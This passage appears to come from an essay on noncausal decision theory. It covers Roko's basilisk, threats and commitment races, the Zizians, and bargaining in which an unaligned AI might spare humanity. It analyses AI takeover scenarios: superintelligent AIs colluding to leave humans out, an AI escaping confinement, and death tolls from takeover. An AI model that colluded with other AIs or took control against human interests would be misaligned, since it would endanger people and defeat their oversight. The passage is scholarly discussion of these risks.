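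- Each side has an accurate model of the other, including what the other wants.
- Each side's act depends on what its model shows. If one civilisation would help regardless, the other could accept the help and give nothing.
- Each side carries out its part, although doing so causes nothing that it wants.

Let q₁ be the probability that the other side helps if this side is going to help, and q₀ the probability that it helps if this side isn't. On a noncausal theory, helping is worthwhile if

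(q₁ − q₀) × benefit > cost

In evidential cooperation, the gap between q₁ and q₀ comes from the similarity of the two agents, but here it comes from prediction. If the other side predicts correctly 90% of the time and helps only when it predicts help, the gap is 0.8, and helping gains 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. At 60% accuracy the gap is 0.2, and helping loses 0.4. Helping is worthwhile only if each side predicts correctly more than two-thirds of the time. Under CDT, neither side helps at any level of accuracy.

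Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, stresses that followers of FDT don't cooperate out of friendliness. If somebody fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem without predicting the player's choice, a follower of FDT takes both. If her opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, she defects, because the rock will cooperate whatever she does.

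A threatener plans to harm someone unless she complies, although harming her would also leave him worse off. He might gain 1,000 if she complies and lose 100 if she doesn't and he harms her. If he thinks she will comply with probability p, the threat is worth 1,000p − 100(1 − p) to him, which is positive if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If he predicts that she will ignore him, he expects to lose 100 by making the threat, so he has no reason to make it.

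### Roko's basilisk

The most famous threat of this kind is Roko's basilisk, which Roko Mijic posted on LessWrong in July 2010. He imagined an otherwise benevolent future superintelligent AI that punishes everyone who had heard of it but did not work to create it. The prospect of punishment is supposed to make people build it sooner. Mijic drew on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and reported that the idea had given someone nightmares. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic on the site for five years, which made the idea much better known.

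The basilisk argument requires the AI to use a noncausal decision theory, but not the person who fears it, since her failure to help would be an ordinary cause of her later punishment. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and punishing them can't change that. An AI that followed CDT would therefore leave them alone. One that followed FDT or UDT would punish them only if a policy of punishing made people more likely to have helped.

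The policy can have that effect only if people today can model the AI well enough to tell whether it will punish them, and they can't. Someone who has read about the basilisk has a vague idea of an AI that punishes, and she would have the same idea if the AI that eventually arrived were merciful, so her behaviour depends on what she has read rather than on what the AI will do. Suppose the AI gains a thousand times as much from one person's help as it loses by punishing her, and few people would help in either case. The policy still benefits the AI only if people are at least about 0.1 percentage points more likely to help an AI that will punish than an otherwise identical AI that won't, and the difference is zero because people can't tell the two apart.

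A benevolent AI would also count the victims' suffering as a harm. Yudkowsky later said that such an AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment and that the blackmail would require knowledge of the AI that humans don't have. He said he had removed the post partly because he worried that some variant might work.

One can still assign a tiny probability to an AI that punishes people for no good reason, but that turns the basilisk into a version of Pascal's mugging. Another AI might just as easily punish the people who did help.

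### When the threatener has already committed

A policy of refusing threats works only if threateners take it into account. Suppose someone can do harm equivalent to 10,000 deaths and demands money that a foundation would otherwise use to save 1,000 lives. If its director would pay, she can expect the threat and loses 1,000 lives. If she would refuse, she loses 10,000 lives whenever a threat comes anyway.

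| Chance of a threat although she would refuse | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Refusing is the better policy only while the chance is below 10%. Her policy doesn't deter a threatener who can't predict her, or who committed to carrying out the threat before learning anything about her. Once his threat has arrived, refusing loses 10,000 lives and paying loses 1,000, so followers of both CDT and EDT pay.

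Soares replies that if people gave in to threateners who had bound themselves in this way, others would bind themselves too. He also thinks that a threat made because it might work will fail against a follower of FDT, who would give in, if at all, only to a threatener who would go ahead knowing that it achieves nothing. But he accepts that the right policy depends on whom one expects to meet. In his example, 10% of opponents are cooperating rocks and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate with a rock, so a follower of FDT cooperates with the rocks. Similarly, she might give in to threats if most threateners were stubborn for no reason. Soares strongly suspects that they are not, though nobody has data on how distant agents behave.

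Both sides can also commit themselves at the same time. Suppose two agents must divide 100 units and get nothing if their demands are incompatible. A common proposal is to demand a fair share and to refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. If one agent demands 80, the other accepts the remaining 20 only 60% of the time. The first agent then averages 0.6 × 80 = 48, less than the 50 it would get by being fair. The second averages 12 instead of the 20 it would get by always accepting, but its policy removes the first agent's incentive to demand 80.

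In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) objects that the greedy side may not choose its demand in response to this policy. An agent who thinks 90% of others will settle for 20 expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 from demanding 80. She also has a reason to commit before learning what the other side will do, since knowing that it won't give way would weaken her position. The other side has the same reason, which leads to what DiGiovanni calls a commitment race, and if both demand 80, both get nothing.

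A shared decision theory doesn't prevent this. Two followers of UDT who both set aside what they know about each other's demands are choosing simultaneously. They may start from different estimates of how often others give way, describe the problem differently, or notice different evidence. *Functional Decision Theory* gives no bargaining rule that would reconcile their demands.

To limit the damage, Yudkowsky suggests that each side list a series of offers, starting with the outcome it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for both sides, but the side making it loses more. They settle where the lists meet, which wastes some of the 100 units but avoids leaving them with nothing. DiGiovanni replies that an agent who is confident the other will back down may refuse to take part, because the other side can safely demand more once it no longer fears a complete breakdown.

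### The Zizians

The group known as the Zizians formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who drew on a version of timeless decision theory. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Roko's basilisk preoccupied her. It quoted a blog post in which she said she had come to believe that, if she kept trying to save the world, hostile AIs would band together and torture her for as long as the universe lasted. She feared punishment for getting in the way of AIs, rather than for failing to help one as in Mijic's story.

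In 2025, prosecutors in Vermont and California charged people they linked to the group with murder in the deaths of a US Border Patrol agent and a landlord. LaSota faced trespassing and weapons charges that year.

People disagree about whether the theory had anything to do with the violence. Some members of the LessWrong community think it did, because a person who believes that others are constantly simulating her to see how she responds may answer every slight with extreme retaliation. Others reply that the alleged crimes make no sense even on the group's own theory, and that grandiose people invent theories to justify what they already want to do. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, instead pointed to the belief that AI will bring either utopia or everyone's death, which she thought was partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

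FDT doesn't recommend retaliation for its own sake, since a policy of retaliating deters only people who predict it and change their behaviour. But someone who misunderstood the theory could still have been influenced by it.

### AIs that bargain with each other

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that humans could not take part in bargains between superintelligent AIs. He thinks 20 such AIs with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Each AI could reason about how the others will act and make its own action depend on that, but humans couldn't do the same because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

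A reader's summary of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares humanity to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial powers off against each other. The two powers understand each other much better than the leader understands either, so they recognize the scheme and reach an agreement with each other.

If Yudkowsky is right, having several AIs protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a disaster happens only if three AIs all turn against humanity, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is 0.1% if their choices are independent, but 10% if they are certain to choose alike. Replacing one such AI with three would therefore lower the risk by 9.9 percentage points in the first case and not at all in the second.

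Rejecting FDT doesn't defeat this argument. DiGiovanni points to a model from game theory in which each player leaves her choice to a program that can read the other player's program. If both programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, neither player can gain by switching to another program. This is true even if both players follow CDT, because each program responds causally to the other.

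The argument is weaker where AIs have to divide something they all want. They may all prefer some agreement to a war and still insist on different agreements, as in the contest over 100 units. DiGiovanni expects that capable agents will usually avoid disastrous conflict, but he doubts that intelligence or a shared decision theory guarantees it. Yudkowsky's outcome is therefore less certain than he suggests, though people might not survive a war between superintelligences either.

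### Whether an AI would spare humanity

Other writers have used noncausal theories to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They suggest that an AI indifferent to people, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, might leave humanity a few stars as its side of a bargain.

Soares thinks this is a misunderstanding. He imagines people who have such an AI in a box and think there is a 50% chance it will hand over half the universe if they let it out. That is worth a quarter of the universe in expectation, which seems better than their prospects with the next AI, so they release it. But they would have released it whether or not it was going to share, so the AI keeps the whole universe and gets twice as many paperclips.

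Let s be the share of the universe the AI would hand over, r₁ the chance that people release it if it is going to pay, and r₀ the chance that they release it if it isn't. Being an AI that pays is better for it only if

r₁ × (1 − s) > r₀

An AI would have reason to give people half the universe in return for its release only if they were more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep the bargain as one that wouldn't. To tell the two apart, they would have to predict how a much more intelligent successor of the AI they can examine will choose in the distant future. Soares adds that they would also have to specify what they want in terms the AI can't misread. People who could do all this could probably build a safe AI without any bargain. He also doubts that people could keep such an AI confined long enough to negotiate.

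The formula is much easier to satisfy when the share is small. Soares considers a single star, which he puts at about 2^-75 of the reachable universe. The AI should then give up the star if doing so makes people even slightly more likely to release the AI, by a factor of about 1 + 2^-75. He replies that a superintelligence could examine how people had made their decision, see that they hadn't been looking at anything relevant, and rule out even a link this weak.

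Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees in a comment on the post that decision theory won't win humanity a large share of the universe. But he thinks the important question is whether an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people, and he doesn't think Soares has shown that it wouldn't.

### Payment from worlds where people succeed

Soares also rejects several plans to make an AI think it might be in a simulation. In one, people promise to use their half of the universe to simulate the AI and reward it for sharing. If the reward is 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% if it shares and 100% if it keeps everything. In another, people threaten to make simulated copies of the AI suffer if it doesn't share, but agents that follow FDT ignore such threats.

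Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a version that avoids both problems. The payment comes from civilisations that did build a safe AI. They simulate worlds like ours, and whenever a simulated AI takes over but lets the people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, they give it ten real planets. An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it gives to this. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and costs it one if it isn't, so it should spare them if

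10p > 1 − p

which means that p must be above 1/11.

The AI can follow CDT here, because if it is in a simulation, its mercy would cause the payment. The successful civilisations need another reason to pay, since paying can't affect any world where people failed. They gain only if an AI elsewhere predicts their policy of paying. Matolcsi says he would pay, and he published the post partly to give a future AI evidence that people like him exist. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) also addresses an unfriendly AI directly and lists reasons why exterminating humanity would not serve its goals.

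A reader doubted that successful people would honour such a promise, comparing Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult would probably keep a childhood vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them. He accepts that someone who wants only as many good lives as possible would rather keep the ten planets than save one.

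The main dispute is over how many successful civilisations there are. The AI loses more than a planet if sparing people delays its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe unreachable. If civilisations like ours succeed with probability P, those that succeed must offer the AI more than (1 − P)/P times the share of the universe it loses by sparing people.

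| Chance of success | Share of their universe that successful civilisations must offer to cover a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 1% | 2 × 10^-8 |
| One in a million | 2 × 10^-4 |
| 2^-75 | More than a trillion times everything they have |

Soares used the last figure in his replies. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and he asks how many random events would have had to go differently for humanity to succeed. If the answer is 75 events, each with even odds, branches where the same people survive are too rare for those people to offer enough in exchange for a star. A person may be 50% confident of success only because she doesn't know whether building a safe AI is easy. If it is hard, it is hard in every nearby branch, so her credence doesn't settle how common the surviving branches are.

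Matolcsi answers that those making the offer needn't be so closely related to us. They could come from histories that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or from other species facing a similar danger. Soares accepts that such civilizations may exist but says they would have many more doomed worlds to save, and that other AIs would be competing for the same resources. Another reader adds that AIs that won could run simulations that reward ruthlessness. Matolcsi thinks people would offer more than these AIs, since many would give far more than one planet to save the Earth.

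The sums support Matolcsi's argument if the chance of success is anywhere near 1%, but he assumes that the AI will take the argument seriously and has no better guess about who might be simulating it. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, tries to avoid the dispute over numbers by assuming an infinite multiverse. It would contain infinitely many human civilisations and infinitely many unfriendly AIs, from which he infers an equal split between the two. As a commenter objected, the infinities don't determine a particular split, and a method that assigns weights to worlds could give humans much less than half.

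### Mercy without simulations

An AI that follows EDT might spare people even if nobody simulates it, because its choice would be evidence about what agents elsewhere will do for its own goals. Some of those agents may want species like ours to survive. Soares argues that friendly agents would achieve more with the same resources by creating good lives in worlds that already have a safe AI. This is a good reply for agents who want as many good lives as possible, but an agent who wants the people now on Earth to survive can't achieve that by creating lives elsewhere. A more serious problem is that, as we saw with evidential cooperation, the AI's choices may be correlated mainly with those of agents that share its goals, so it would gain little from pleasing anyone else.

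A commenter on Soares's post puts more hope in an extreme form of UDT, though he admits the idea may be crazy. In this version, an AI would choose its policy as if it didn't yet know which agent it was or what it valued. It would then have a reason to leave something for humans, since it could have turned out to be human. But an AI that already knows its goals has no obvious reason to start reasoning this way.

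Recent discussion has focused less on decision theory and more on how few resources an AI would give up by sparing people. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post by Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its long-run resources by well under a billionth. With so little at stake, a weak preference for keeping people alive, whether from a bargain or a trace of kindness, could be enough to save them, but so could a weak preference for doing something else with the Earth lead the AI to kill them.

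Even if sparing people after a takeover would take few resources, that wouldn't protect them during the takeover. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagreed with Greenblatt in 2026 about how likely different death tolls are. He thinks people would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

How much merciful AIs reduce the value of the foundation's extinction-risk grant depends on how many lives the director assumes the future would contain without a takeover. Suppose the grant lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in a trillion, and half of all such AIs would let people live on Earth for a billion years, as Matolcsi asks. If the future without a takeover would contain 10^16 lives, all on Earth, those AIs would prevent none of them, and the grant is worth 5,000 lives instead of 10,000.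 If people would otherwise have settled space and lived 10^32 lives, keeping the Earth would preserve only one part in 10^16 of that future, so the grant is still worth almost exactly 10^20 lives.
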